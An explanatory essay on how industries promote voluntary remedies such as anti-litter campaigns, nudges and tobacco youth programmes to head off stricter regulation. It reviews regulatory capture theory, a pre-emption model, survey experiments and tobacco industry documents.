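# When industries propose the remedy for harms their own products cause

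## What an industry-proposed remedy is and how it can shape regulation

An industry-proposed remedy is a way of reducing a product's harm that the product's makers promote to the public or to lawmakers. Makers of harmful products often offer one. Tobacco companies sell nicotine products that do not burn tobacco. Oil and power companies promote carbon capture and storage, which separates carbon dioxide from a plant's gases and buries it underground. Social media companies fund lessons that teach young people to handle what they meet online.

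An industry-proposed remedy can reduce the harm, but it can also make a tougher law less likely, since lawmakers who think a problem is being handled have less reason to act. Either effect can occur without the other. A company's motive also doesn't determine whether its remedy works, since a company that mainly wants to prevent a law may promote something effective, and one that sincerely wants to help may promote something useless.

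A company pursues a pre-emption strategy when it promotes a remedy to prevent, delay or weaken a stricter rule, such as a tax, a ban or a design requirement. That rule, called the stricter alternative, must be one that people were seriously discussing at the time.

In US law, "preemption" means that a national law cancels state laws on the same matter. For example, Carpenter and Moss (2014) describe in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* how two federal agencies ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not bind the national banks and savings institutions they supervised. This differs from an industry's pre-emption strategy, which aims to head off stricter regulation. The two can overlap when an industry backs a mild national law because it would override stricter state ones, but a pre-emption strategy can also succeed because no law passes.

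Many remedies are self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules without legal force and applies them to itself. Others are literacy programmes, which teach users to cope with a product's risks but don't change the product. Others are harm reduction measures, which lower the damage from a habit without requiring people to give it up.

### Regulatory capture

Much of the suspicion of such remedies draws on the idea of regulatory capture. Carpenter, a political scientist, and Moss, a historian of economic policy, define capture as an industry repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own, through its own intent and action. Older theory, above all the economist George Stigler's work in 1971, dealt mainly with established firms obtaining rules that keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms get regulators or legislators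 to weaken rules, enforce them feebly or drop them. An industry-proposed remedy can serve either purpose. A voluntary code that replaces a needed law would be corrosive capture. A law that the largest firms helped to write, and that only they can afford to obey, would fit Stigler's version.

Carpenter and Moss think people allege regulatory capture far more often than they prove it. In their view, anyone who alleges it should give an account of the public interest that others could dispute, and show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. Since a motive alone is not enough, the accuser should also show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the shift.

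In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that with age it would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". The letter shows that one interested observer expected the commission to side with the railroads. Scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but establishing that would require evidence from the commission's decisions, and the letter contains none.

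### Ways a remedy can change regulation

Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Political Activity*, catalogued the methods that tobacco, alcohol, processed-food and gambling companies use to influence policy, drawing on 35 published studies as well as interviews and workshops. They found that these companies tend to present measures that target individuals and leave business undisturbed as good solutions, and laws that apply to everybody as bad ones. The catalogue does not measure how often the companies succeed, and it cannot show how often a company's proposal is harmless, because the underlying studies all concern industry influence.

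Most simply, an industry-proposed remedy can take the place of a rule. *Stop, don't touch, run away!* (van Schalkwyk, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines Eddie Eagle, a programme that the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main American gun lobby, launched in 1988 to teach children what to do if they find a gun. The NRA, whose lobbying arm opposes gun control, says the programme has reached more than 32 million children. A 2018 review of gun-safety lessons for children found that they do not make children less likely to handle a gun when no adult is watching.

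The NRA's Eddie Eagle program also moves responsibility from the gun maker to the user. The lessons present finding a gun in a parent's bedroom as normal and the child's reaction as the problem to correct. Van Schalkwyk and her colleagues studied the NRA's own websites, films and articles, which are good evidence of the program's message but only weak evidence that it caused any particular gun law to fail.

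A remedy can also delay regulation. Lawmakers may agree to wait and see whether a voluntary measure works, and by the time they know, political support for regulating has often faded. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a related "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which a threatened industry casts doubt on the evidence of harm to delay regulation until long after it was needed. A company that offers a remedy can concede the harm and still ask lawmakers to wait.

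Industries sometimes supply some of the text of the laws that regulate them. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes how California passed its consumer privacy act in 2018. A wealthy property developer had paid for a ballot initiative that would have put strong privacy rules directly to the voters. Legislators hurried through their own bill to head it off, relying in part on wording from lobbyists and industry insiders, which softened the requirements. Dickinson, who is sceptical of technology-specific laws in general, reads the episode as a warning about regulatory capture, but he grants that the act meaningfully expanded users' rights and that all this could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith.

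The same act illustrates the burden on rivals. Large companies could absorb the cost of complying, while the state's own impact assessment projected that small firms would bear a disproportionate share. The cigarette company Philip Morris lobbied hard in the 2000s for federal regulation of tobacco, and Wallach writes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, that it is easy to see this as a way to hinder upstart competitors. How common the tactic is remains disputed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies in recent decades have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competition, and have more often used existing rules to their advantage.

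Proposing a remedy also gives a company access and credibility. The company has a reason to take part in policy discussions, and officials who lack technical knowledge have a reason to invite it. Ulucanlar and colleagues list offering expertise and offering to draft policy among the standard ways companies gain access to policymakers. According to *How to Disrupt Harmful Corporate Political Activity?*, a commentary on their work, gambling and food companies now call themselves "part of the solution", much as tobacco companies did in the 1980s.

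### The anti-litter campaigns

Drinks containers in the United States show most of these effects. In the early twentieth century, brewers and soft-drink companies shipped their products in returnable bottles. Throwaway cans and bottles spared producers the cost of collecting empties and left cities to deal with the rubbish. In 1953 Vermont banned throwaway beer containers, partly because farmers complained that containers thrown into fields damaged machinery and injured cows.

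That October, packaging and drinks companies met in New York with conservation groups, garden clubs, the Boy Scouts and state highway departments, and within a year the group had become a national organisation, Keep America Beautiful. Keep America Beautiful's *Key Milestones in Our History* attributes the founding to a shared concern about roadside litter, and its long list of campaigns has no entry on deposit laws. Container Recycling Institute's *Keeping America Befuddled* (2006) says the catalyst was the companies' fear that government would make them responsible for the waste. Both may be true, since litter was a real nuisance and the Vermont ban threatened the companies. Vermont let the ban lapse in 1957 under pressure from brewers and can makers.

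The campaigns told Americans that litter was their own fault. In *Inside Plastic Executives' Late-20th-Century Campaign to Blame Consumers for Their Industry's Waste*, Gardiner quotes an advertisement that read, "Keeping America clean and beautiful is your job". The best-known advertisement, a 1971 television spot, showed a man in Native American dress weeping beside a littered road, and closed with the line that people start pollution and people can stop it. Few viewers knew that the sponsors included Coca-Cola, Pepsi, Philip Morris and the American Can Company.

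The stricter alternative was the "bottle bill", a law adding a small refundable deposit, typically five cents, to the price of each drink. By 1972 legislators had introduced more than 350 state and local bills for deposits or other limits on throwaway containers, but only a couple of dozen had passed. In Washington state, a deposit measure polled at 80 percent a few weeks before the 1970 vote but lost 51 to 49 after the industry spent $2 million on advertising against it. Oregon passed the first statewide deposit law in 1971. An analysis a year after the law took effect found 35 percent less roadside litter and nearly 400 million fewer cans and bottles in use, although drink sales had kept growing.

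When anti-litter advertising was no longer enough, the industry turned to recycling. Elmore (2012), in *The American Beverage Industry and the Development of Curbside Recycling Programs, 1950–2000*, argues that drinks and canning companies promoted household recycling to fight deposit bills. City governments would run the collection, largely with taxpayers' money. The number of kerbside programmes grew from about 600 in 1989 to more than 4,000 in 1992, according to Elmore's figures in the extracts published as *Curbside Recycling and the Beverage Industry*. Small bottlers that still relied on returnable bottles gained nothing from this public service, which collected their larger rivals' throwaway containers. According to EESI's *Bottle Bills and Curbside Collection* (2018), eleven states have adopted a deposit law, most recently Hawaii in 2002. Delaware has since repealed its law.

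### What makes a remedy a pre-emption strategy

A proposal counts as an industry-proposed remedy only if a stricter rule is under active discussion, the industry has an interest in avoiding that rule, the proposed remedy is weaker, and the proposal affects the outcome.

Drinks companies had a clear interest in avoiding deposit laws, which would have returned to them a cost they had passed to cities. Carpenter and Moss would also look for intent, and there is some evidence of it. Gardiner reports that a Keep America Beautiful executive called supporters of deposit laws "communists" and urged the group to fight them. According to EBSCO's *Keep America Beautiful Is Founded*, two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society, left the advisory board after some of the organisation's leaders opposed deposits. The stricter alternative was a real option from the start, in Vermont,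 and remained one for decades.

Whether the remedy was weaker depends on the problem it was meant to solve. If the problem was the volume of throwaway packaging, the campaigns were weaker even if they fully succeeded, because there would be just as many cans to collect if everyone used a litter bin. If the problem was only litter, we would need to measure the advertising's effect and compare it with Oregon's 35 percent.

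It is hardest to show that the remedy affected the outcome. Many bottle bills failed after companies threatened to close plants or bought advertising against them, and those tactics might have worked without any anti-litter campaign. The best sign that the remedy mattered comes from Yonkers, New York, where a deposit proposal with bipartisan support stalled in 1971. One councilman explained that he had learned that companies were "facing the waste problem themselves", and asked who could solve problems better than private industry. This is one vote in one city, but it shows a lawmaker treating the industry's own efforts as a reason not to regulate.

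### Three views, and the evidence that bears on them

People who accept all of this still disagree about what lawmakers should do with an industry's proposal. Some would keep firms with a conflict of interest out of policymaking, a position close to that of Ulucanlar and colleagues, who regard corporate political activity as a corruption of democracy. Others hold that firms know their products best and can act fastest, as proponents of self-regulation argue in *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025). Still others say that only a proposal's content matters, and Wallach leans this way when he complains that alleging capture lets critics avoid showing why a policy is bad.

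Evidence on these views comes in several kinds, and each answers a different question.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal company documents | Motive: why a firm promoted the remedy | Whether the remedy works, and whether lawmakers were swayed |
| Trials | Efficacy: whether the remedy reduces harm among the people who receive it | Motive, and results in ordinary use |
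| Plant records, sales and usage data | Efficacy in practice: how much carbon a plant captured, how many parents switched on a control | What a stricter rule would have achieved |
| Survey experiments | Effect on law, at one remove: whether news of a remedy lowers support for regulation | Whether votes in a legislature follow |
| Comparisons with binding rules | Efficacy against the stricter alternative | Why the firms preferred their own remedy |
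| Lobbying and legislative records | Effect on law: who asked for what, and how the text changed | Whether the change made the public worse off |

Motive is the most unevenly documented of the three. Lawsuits in the 1990s made millions of internal tobacco industry documents public, and few other industries have had their files opened on that scale. A lack of evidence of bad intentions in other industries may therefore mean only that nobody has forced the companies to release their documents.

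## Whether a voluntary remedy lowers the demand for law: a model and survey experiments

The Yonkers councilman saw less need for a deposit law because companies were already tackling the waste, much as some economists would predict. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modeled firms that cut pollution voluntarily so that the public won't find it worthwhile to campaign for a law.

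Maxwell and his colleagues adapted a theory about market entry. In the usual version, an established firm deters a newcomer by making the newcomer's prospects worse, for instance by building so much capacity that prices would collapse if anyone else came in. In their version, the newcomer is the public, and entry means political action, which takes effort because people have to learn about the problem, organise and lobby. The firm keeps the public out by making it better off. Each voluntary cut leaves less for a law to add, until a law is no longer worth the effort of winning it.

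### A worked example

Suppose a law would cut the harm by 100 units, and winning it would cost the public 40 units' worth of time and money, for a net gain of 60. If firms have voluntarily cut the harm by only 30, people still do better by campaigning. Once the voluntary cut reaches 60, they have nothing to gain from a campaign. In general, if the law would cut the harm by L and the campaign would cost c, the smallest voluntary cut that stops the campaign is L − c.

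The public ends with 60 whether or not it campaigns. The firms cut 60 units of harm where the law would have required 100, so they save the cost of cutting the other 40. Pre-emption can therefore be harmless in this model, and society as a whole may even gain. If each unit of harm costs firms half a unit to remove, the law yields a net benefit of 10 (100, less 40 for the campaign and 50 for the cuts), while the voluntary route yields 30 (60, less 30 for the cuts).

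Suppose that a scandal makes campaigning easier. Newspapers cover the problem for free, volunteers come forward, and the cost of a campaign falls from 40 to 10. The firms must now offer 90, which the public accepts, even though the law would do no more good than before. Conversely, a very harmful product may draw only a small offer. If a law would bring 200 units of benefit, but the victims are scattered and a campaign would cost them 190, an offer of 10 is enough to prevent one.

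Maxwell and colleagues checked their theory against data on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation. They found that firms cut their releases when membership rose. This fits the model, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that customers and employees had come to care more about pollution and firms were responding to them rather than to the threat of a law.

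### When pre-emption stops being harmless

The result depends on the public knowing how much the firms have cut the harm. Suppose people believe the cut is 60 when it is really 20. As before, they don't campaign, and they get a cut of only 20. Had they known, they would have campaigned and got 60, so the false belief leaves them 40 units worse off. The firms save the cost of cutting those 40 units, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. A voluntary cut that outsiders can measure is therefore much safer for the public than one that only the company can see.

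The threat of a law must also be credible. Suppose a campaign has an even chance of success, and the firms would withdraw their offer if it began. The campaign is then worth 50 (half of 100) minus its cost of 40, or 10, so an offer of 10 stops it. If the chance of success falls to 40 percent, the campaign is worth nothing and the firms need not offer anything.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers agreements in which a government gives firms good publicity and modest technical help if they reach environmental goals. Earlier models treated these agreements as a cheap way to head off clumsy regulation. Lyon argues that they may instead be weak tools that governments fall back on when political opposition has already ruled out a tax. In that case the agreement achieves little, but it hasn't blocked the tax. A weak voluntary programme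 is therefore not by itself evidence that industry has pre-empted regulation.

A law stays in force until someone repeals it, whereas a firm can quietly reverse a voluntary cut. If campaigners could regroup at the same cost as before, the firms would have to keep their cut at 60. But volunteers drift away and journalists move on. If reviving the campaign would cost 80, the firms can let their cut slip to 20 without provoking a new campaign. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the economists Egorov and Harstad model the same contest over time. The possibility of self-regulation saves on administration in their model but also causes delay.

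The example also assumes that the public has not yet spent anything. If campaigners have already spent 35 of their 40 and have a measure on the ballot, finishing would cost them 5 and bring 100, so they should refuse any offer below 95. Settling for 60 would leave them 35 worse off than finishing. Supporters of deposit laws in Washington state were roughly in this position in 1970, when their measure had reached the voters.

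The model also assumes that the people who would pay for the campaign are the same people who would benefit from the law. This seems to me its weakest assumption, or at least its least realistic.

A voluntary cut often leaves some people worse off than a law would. If the law would bring 100 units to people who take no part in politics, such as children or those living downstream, the voluntary cut gives them only 60. They would have contributed nothing to the campaign for the law, so they save nothing by avoiding it and lose 40.

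### Firms that want a law

Companies make voluntary cuts for other reasons too. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, mentions that pollution may be a symptom of wasteful production, in which case cutting it saves money. Innes and Sam (2008) list several more: avoiding future liability, deterring boycotts, attracting fewer inspections, and prompting tighter standards that raise rivals' costs.

In the last of these, the firm wants the law, which is the opposite of pre-emption. If one of two equal-sized firms has voluntarily cut its pollution by 60 percent and the other has done nothing, a law requiring an 80 percent cut leaves the first with another 20 percentage points to cut and its rival with all 80. Parella, in *Levelling the Field Through Transnational Regulation*, argues that companies facing stricter rules than their competitors may support international regulation for this reason,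 because it shifts some compliance costs to rivals. She adds that uneven rules are not enough on their own, and that other factors matter, such as how much of the world the company operates in.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called the alliances that can result "bootleggers and Baptists". Some American communities banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The bootleggers could hardly argue for the bans in public, but the Baptists did, and a politician could vote for a ban and cite only the moral reasons.

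Whether the bootleggers' support counts against a law depends on where their profit comes from, although people sometimes use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" as if that support were enough to discredit the law. Bootleggers profited because people kept drinking on Sundays, so their support was a sign that the ban wasn't fully working. If a large manufacturer profits because its rivals cannot afford cleaner equipment, pollution still falls, although customers may pay more.

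Sincere allies can also make a substitute for law more credible, as the garden clubs and Boy Scouts did for the packaging companies in Keep America Beautiful.

### Experiments on companies' voluntary programmes

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the model's central claim that a modest voluntary effort reduces demand for a stricter law. They ran survey experiments on voters, activists and government officials. The National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped with the study of activists. The experiments covered six environmental issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

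Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much tougher government rules. The results for activists and officials matter most, because activists bear the cost of campaigning and officials write many of the rules.

The effects were strongest when every company in an industry joined. In the model, this is because partial participation leaves most of the harm for a law to address. If firms with a fifth of the market cut their share of the harm by 60 percent, the total falls by only 12 percent. The need for wide participation also makes it harder for an industry to pre-empt a law, because each firm would prefer its competitors to pay for the programme.

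In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) instead found that support for legislation can increase when companies announce practices they adopted under pressure from activists, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. They began with two competing hypotheses. Such announcements might lower support for legislation, because people would think the problem was under control, or raise it, because people would realise that there was a problem worth regulating. Their two studies also found that the effect differs with people's political orientation.

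The two sets of results may be compatible, because the researchers asked about different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about legislation that would require the same practice the company had adopted. A company that switches to cage-free eggs shows that the switch is affordable, so a law requiring it of everyone looks more reasonable. Malhotra and colleagues asked about government rules much stricter than the voluntary programme, and a modest programme does not show that stricter rules are affordable. If this is right, a voluntary remedy may raise support for a law that copies it but lower support for a law that goes further. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

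### Nudges and the carbon tax

A nudge is a change in how people encounter a choice that steers them without removing any options. Nudges are not usually an industry's idea, but like many remedies that industries propose, they are cheap, mild and painless. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, explains that the research was prompted by a 2017 remark from the economist Richard Thaler, a leading advocate of nudges. Thaler said that the only reference anyone gave for the worry that nudges displace stronger policies was a newspaper opinion piece, which Loewenstein had co-written. The three researchers set out to supply the missing evidence.

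The nudge would enrol households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. The stronger policy was a tax of $40 on each ton of carbon emissions. The researchers asked people to imagine being a policymaker. Some could choose only between the tax and doing nothing, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments everyone considered both policies, and the researchers varied which came first.

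| Experiment | Respondents | Support for the tax, alone or first | Support for the tax with the nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the original | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Same, with the tax's costs to consumers spelled out | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costs spelled out, new sample | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Costs spelled out, with a nudge about pensions instead | 400 | 44% | 44% |
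| Tax first or nudge first | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Alumni of a public policy school, tax first or nudge first | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Last experiment, tax first or nudge first | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Most respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three of the drops in the table were not statistically significant at the usual level: the repeat of the original, the version that spelled out the costs to the same pool of respondents, and the last experiment. The pooled effect in the environmental experiments was 0.30 standard deviations, or about 15 percentage points when opinion is evenly split.

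The pension nudge, which encouraged people to save for retirement, did not reduce support for the tax. This suggests that people did not simply dislike adopting two policies at once, since any second policy would then have reduced support. But the pension nudge did reduce support for an expansion of social security, from 59 to 41 percent.

Offering people the carbon tax first, by contrast, did not make them less willing to adopt the nudge, which about 86 percent supported regardless of order.

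The alumni were the closest this team came to studying real policymakers. Just over half said their current or past work involved public policy, and the nudge reduced support for the tax among that group too. Of the 4,455 alumni the researchers emailed, 641 finished the survey, so the respondents may have been unusually interested people.

Lower support for the tax can be reasonable, since in the model a voter who sees that the harm is already falling should want a law less. The last experiment helps to separate this response from a false belief. When the researchers told people that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, support for the tax rose from 60 to 72 percent, as high as when the tax came first. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes raised support to 73 percent. Neither message reduced support for the nudge.

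So at least part of the drop came from people overrating the mild policy, like the public in the model that believes the cut is 60 when it is really 20. They had heard about an easy option and assumed, without being lied to, that it would do a lot. A government can easily correct that impression, but a company promoting its own remedy has little reason to explain how small the effect is.

### Reminding people what they have already done

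Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, studied actions people had taken themselves. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan stopped most of its reactors, and a national *setsuden* (power saving) campaign urged households to turn down air conditioning and unplug appliances. About four years later, Werfel surveyed around 12,000 people. Half ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken on a checklist. The rest received either a description of the campaign without a checklist or nothing about it.

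People who filled in the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, according to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017). They also rated individual action as more important than government action and ranked energy and the environment lower among national priorities. The effect did not depend on political ideology.

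Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes moved furthest from their earlier answers, against government action. In other surveys, a checklist with only one very easy action had no clear effect. People who ticked a box saying recycling was important were 15 percent less likely to support the tax, and the effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment. Werfel also tested whether feeling morally good about oneself was the cause, but the results were inconclusive. He favours the explanation that people felt enough had been done.

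Werfel randomly chose who would report their energy saving, not who would save energy, so his main result concerns the effect of a reminder. People who ticked many boxes may differ from people who ticked few in ways that also affect their views on tax. The campaign he studied was also a national effort in an emergency, with no company trying to avoid a tax.

A similar experiment in farming, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022), asked respondents to think about low-cost ways of reducing emissions before asking whether they supported national climate policy. Thinking about these measures also reduced support for the policy.

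### Individual fixes and system fixes

Loewenstein later drew a much broader conclusion from this kind of evidence. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) distinguish policies that try to change individuals' behaviour within existing rules (the "i-frame") from policies that change the rules, such as taxes, bans and standards (the "s-frame"). Both had spent much of their careers on i-frame policies, and they now think this was a mistake.

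Part of their complaint is that individual fixes do little. They cite an analysis of 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, which covered 23 million people and found an average effect of 1.4 percent, compared with 8.7 percent for nudges in academic journals. Selective publication explained about 70 percent of the gap.

Their more serious complaint is that individual fixes weaken support for systemic ones. They argue that people find it hard to see a problem in two ways at once, and that people treat responsibility as something to divide up, so blaming individuals more means blaming the system less. They also argue that people worry less about a risk once they have done one thing about it. American farmers who had adapted to climate change, for example, were less supportive of government climate policy. These general psychological findings only suggest that crowding out might happen.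 The direct evidence comes from experiments on nudges and energy saving.

Chater and Loewenstein add that individual fixes compete with system fixes for officials' time and researchers' effort. Individual fixes also affect what counts as good evidence. A government can easily run a randomised trial of a reworded letter but can rarely run one of a new tax, so a government that insists on trials will tend to choose individual fixes.

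They then point out that companies opposed to taxes and regulation have promoted individual fixes for decades. They take this as indirect evidence that the fixes reduce support for stronger rules, since companies would not otherwise spend so much on them. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because companies may misjudge what works or fund such campaigns for the sake of their reputation.

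The article drew dozens of commentaries, to which Chater and Loewenstein reply in *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023). Thaler, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and Michael Hallsworth, who has worked on nudges in government, thought the article's concerns misplaced or overstated. Sunstein compared its account of corporate influence to a conspiracy theory. Chater and Loewenstein answer that no conspiracy is necessary, because each company can pursue its own interest through public relations and lobbying without coordinating.

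Another objection came from two commentators who accept much of the argument about corporate influence. They say that if companies shape regulation so effectively, governments should be more careful about regulating, because a bad regulation can do great damage while a bad nudge wastes some money. Chater and Loewenstein agree about the danger, but reply that the worst regulations tend to be the ones that powerful interests write for themselves. No survey experiment can settle the remaining disagreement about whether a government vulnerable to lobbying should be trusted with stronger rules.

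### Evidence that crowding out is small or absent

Chater and Loewenstein report evidence that complicates their case. A 2014 review by Truelove and colleagues found mixed results on whether recycling affects support for recycling policies. A 2019 meta-analysis by Maki and colleagues found that environmentally friendly behaviour slightly reduced support for policy, but made people more likely to say they intended to do other environmentally friendly things. Chater and Loewenstein stress that the effect on policy support was negative, but its small size deserves equal emphasis.

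Some studies have found that one good habit encourages another. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* notes that people who save energy are also more likely to recycle, share rides and use less water. But this evidence is about behaviour, and people who recycle more could still become less supportive of a carbon tax.

The way a small step is presented probably affects whether it crowds out support for policy. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting individual actions as steps towards the larger goal of limiting climate change, so that people who take one do not feel they have finished the job. Together with the effect of telling people how little a nudge achieves, this suggests that promoters of a small step can avoid crowding out if they want to, but someone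 pursuing a pre-emption strategy wants crowding out to happen.

Evidence on whether the small steps work comes from trials of literacy programmes and comparisons of voluntary with binding programmes, not from these experiments.

### From survey answers to legislation

People in these surveys made hypothetical decisions soon after reading about the remedy. The results do not show how long the effect lasts or whether it persists after people hear counterarguments. In a real debate, opponents would attack the voluntary programme as inadequate, and the nudge experiments suggest that this could restore support for a law.

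Survey responses can also be a poor guide to how people vote. Support for Washington state's deposit measure fell by 31 points in the last weeks before the vote, while the industry advertised against it, a larger drop than any in the table above. If advertising can lower support this much, crowding out may be one of the less important ways an industry defeats a law, although the two could also work together.

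Legislators do not simply follow average opinion either. Seven in ten respondents in the original nudge experiment backed the carbon tax when it was the only policy on offer, yet carbon taxes were rare. Whether a bill passes depends on who campaigns for it, who pays for the advertising and whether a committee takes it up. The model focuses on people deciding whether to campaign, and a survey respondent who opposes a tax may never have considered campaigning for one.

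Firms tend to offer voluntary cuts when a law is already likely, as the data on toxic chemicals suggest. Voluntary programmes and new laws will therefore often appear together in the historical record, and a simple comparison could make it look as though the programmes encourage laws. Researchers avoid this problem in survey experiments by choosing at random who hears about a remedy. But the officials and policy school alumni who took part answered alone, with no party leaders, donors or constituents to consider, and did not have to defend their choice afterwards.

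## Tobacco: internal documents, quitting trials and cigarette sales

Tobacco companies' internal files, which lawsuits forced them to hand over, sometimes show why a company promotes a remedy, which survey experiments cannot do. American states sued cigarette makers in the 1990s to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In 1998 Philip Morris and three other companies settled with 46 states for $206 billion over 25 years, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. Litigation has released more than 14 million documents, according to *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes* (McDaniel, Lown and Malone, 2017), and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) keeps them in a searchable archive. *Low Tar*, by the Centre for Tobacco Control Research, describes a smaller British collection, which a House of Commons committee obtained in 1999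 from five advertising agencies that worked for tobacco companies and which researchers later scanned.

These files are rare evidence of motive because they were not written for the public. A company will say in a press release that its youth programme protects children, whatever it wants from the programme, but it has to tell its lobbyists what the programme is for.

The internal documents have limits. Peeters and Gilmore (2013), in *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe*, narrowed more than 15,000 documents to about 416 and acknowledge that their search terms may have missed relevant ones. The collections leave out companies the lawsuits did not reach, such as Imperial Tobacco and Japan Tobacco International, and most of the documents Peeters and Gilmore found predate 2002. A memo also records what one employee thought or wanted a superior to hear. Most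 researchers who publish on the files work in tobacco control, so they are likely to notice damning memos sooner than unremarkable ones.

### Britain's voluntary agreements

The Royal College of Physicians published its first report on smoking and health in 1962. For about three decades afterwards, British governments mostly negotiated with the tobacco industry instead of legislating. The first voluntary agreement, in 1972, put "health hints" on cigarette packs, such as advice to leave a long stub (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, 2025). The law did not require health warnings until 1991, and they covered only 6 percent of the pack.

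A 1989 strategic planning document prepared for a major British tobacco company helps to explain why the industry liked voluntary agreements on labels and marketing. On Gilmore and colleagues' reading, the companies knew that these agreements did not work, but promoted them to keep out binding rules and to gain credibility with governments and access to them. Studies from the late 1980s found that children still saw a great deal of tobacco marketing after the industry had agreed to restrict it.

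The document is good evidence of what the industry thought in 1989, but not of what anyone expected when the first agreement was made in 1972. It also doesn't show that the agreements blocked a law. The 1991 warnings followed a European directive that Margaret Thatcher's government had opposed, so ministers may have needed little persuading not to legislate. Britain may have been closer to the situation Lyon describes, in which a government accepts a weak agreement because anything stronger is already politically impossible.

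### Youth smoking prevention

In the 1980s American tobacco companies began paying for programmes that told young people not to smoke. Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002), in *Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs*, concluded that the industry started them to prevent restrictive laws, and then used them to fight tobacco taxes, indoor smoking bans and marketing restrictions around the world. The programmes presented smoking as a choice for adults and did not discuss its dangers.

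Landman and her colleagues read nearly 500 documents, and UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002) describes some of them. In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, asked its lobbyists to rate the youth programmes as a legislative tool. In a 1991 document, Philip Morris planned to judge its youth initiatives by whether legislators introduced and passed fewer restrictions on its sales and marketing, and whether they passed laws the industry liked. These criteria are stronger evidence of the company's aims than a stray remark in a letter. Landman and her colleagues found no industry study of whether the programmes reduced smoking.

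In 1998, Philip Morris created a Youth Smoking Prevention Department with a budget of $100 million a year, while Congress was considering a bill that would have fined companies for missing targets on youth smoking. According to McDaniel and colleagues, the company chose a senior marketing executive, Carolyn Levy, to run it. Public health campaigns aim for people never to start smoking, but Levy later testified at a trial that the company's programmes aimed to delay smoking until the age of 18, as HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking* reports.

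The documents don't show whether the advertisements worked. *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising* (Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2006) uses television ratings from 75 American media markets to estimate how often the average young person there saw the companies' advertisements. It combines the ratings with school surveys of 103,172 pupils from 1999 to 2002, and adjusts for differences in tobacco policy and for other anti-smoking advertising.

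Advertisements aimed at young people had little relation to what they believed about smoking or whether they smoked. Advertisements telling parents to talk to their children did worse. Among pupils in grades 10 and 12, roughly 15 to 18 years old, each additional viewing in the previous four months went with these changes:

| Outcome | Odds ratio per extra viewing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
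| Seeing smoking as harmful | 0.93 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| Approving of smoking | 1.11 | 1.03 to 1.20 |
| Intending to smoke in future | 1.12 | 1.04 to 1.21 |
| Having smoked in the past 30 days | 1.12 | 1.04 to 1.19 |

An odds ratio of 1.12 multiplies the odds of smoking by 1.12. If 20 pupils in 100 smoke, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.12 gives 0.28, or about 22 smokers in 100.

That is a large effect for one advertisement, and some of it may not be real, because the advertisements were not assigned at random. If Philip Morris bought more airtime in places where teenage smoking was already harder to reduce, for reasons the researchers could not measure, the advertisements would look harmful even if they had no effect. But any benefit should have been detectable among more than 100,000 pupils, and the researchers found none.

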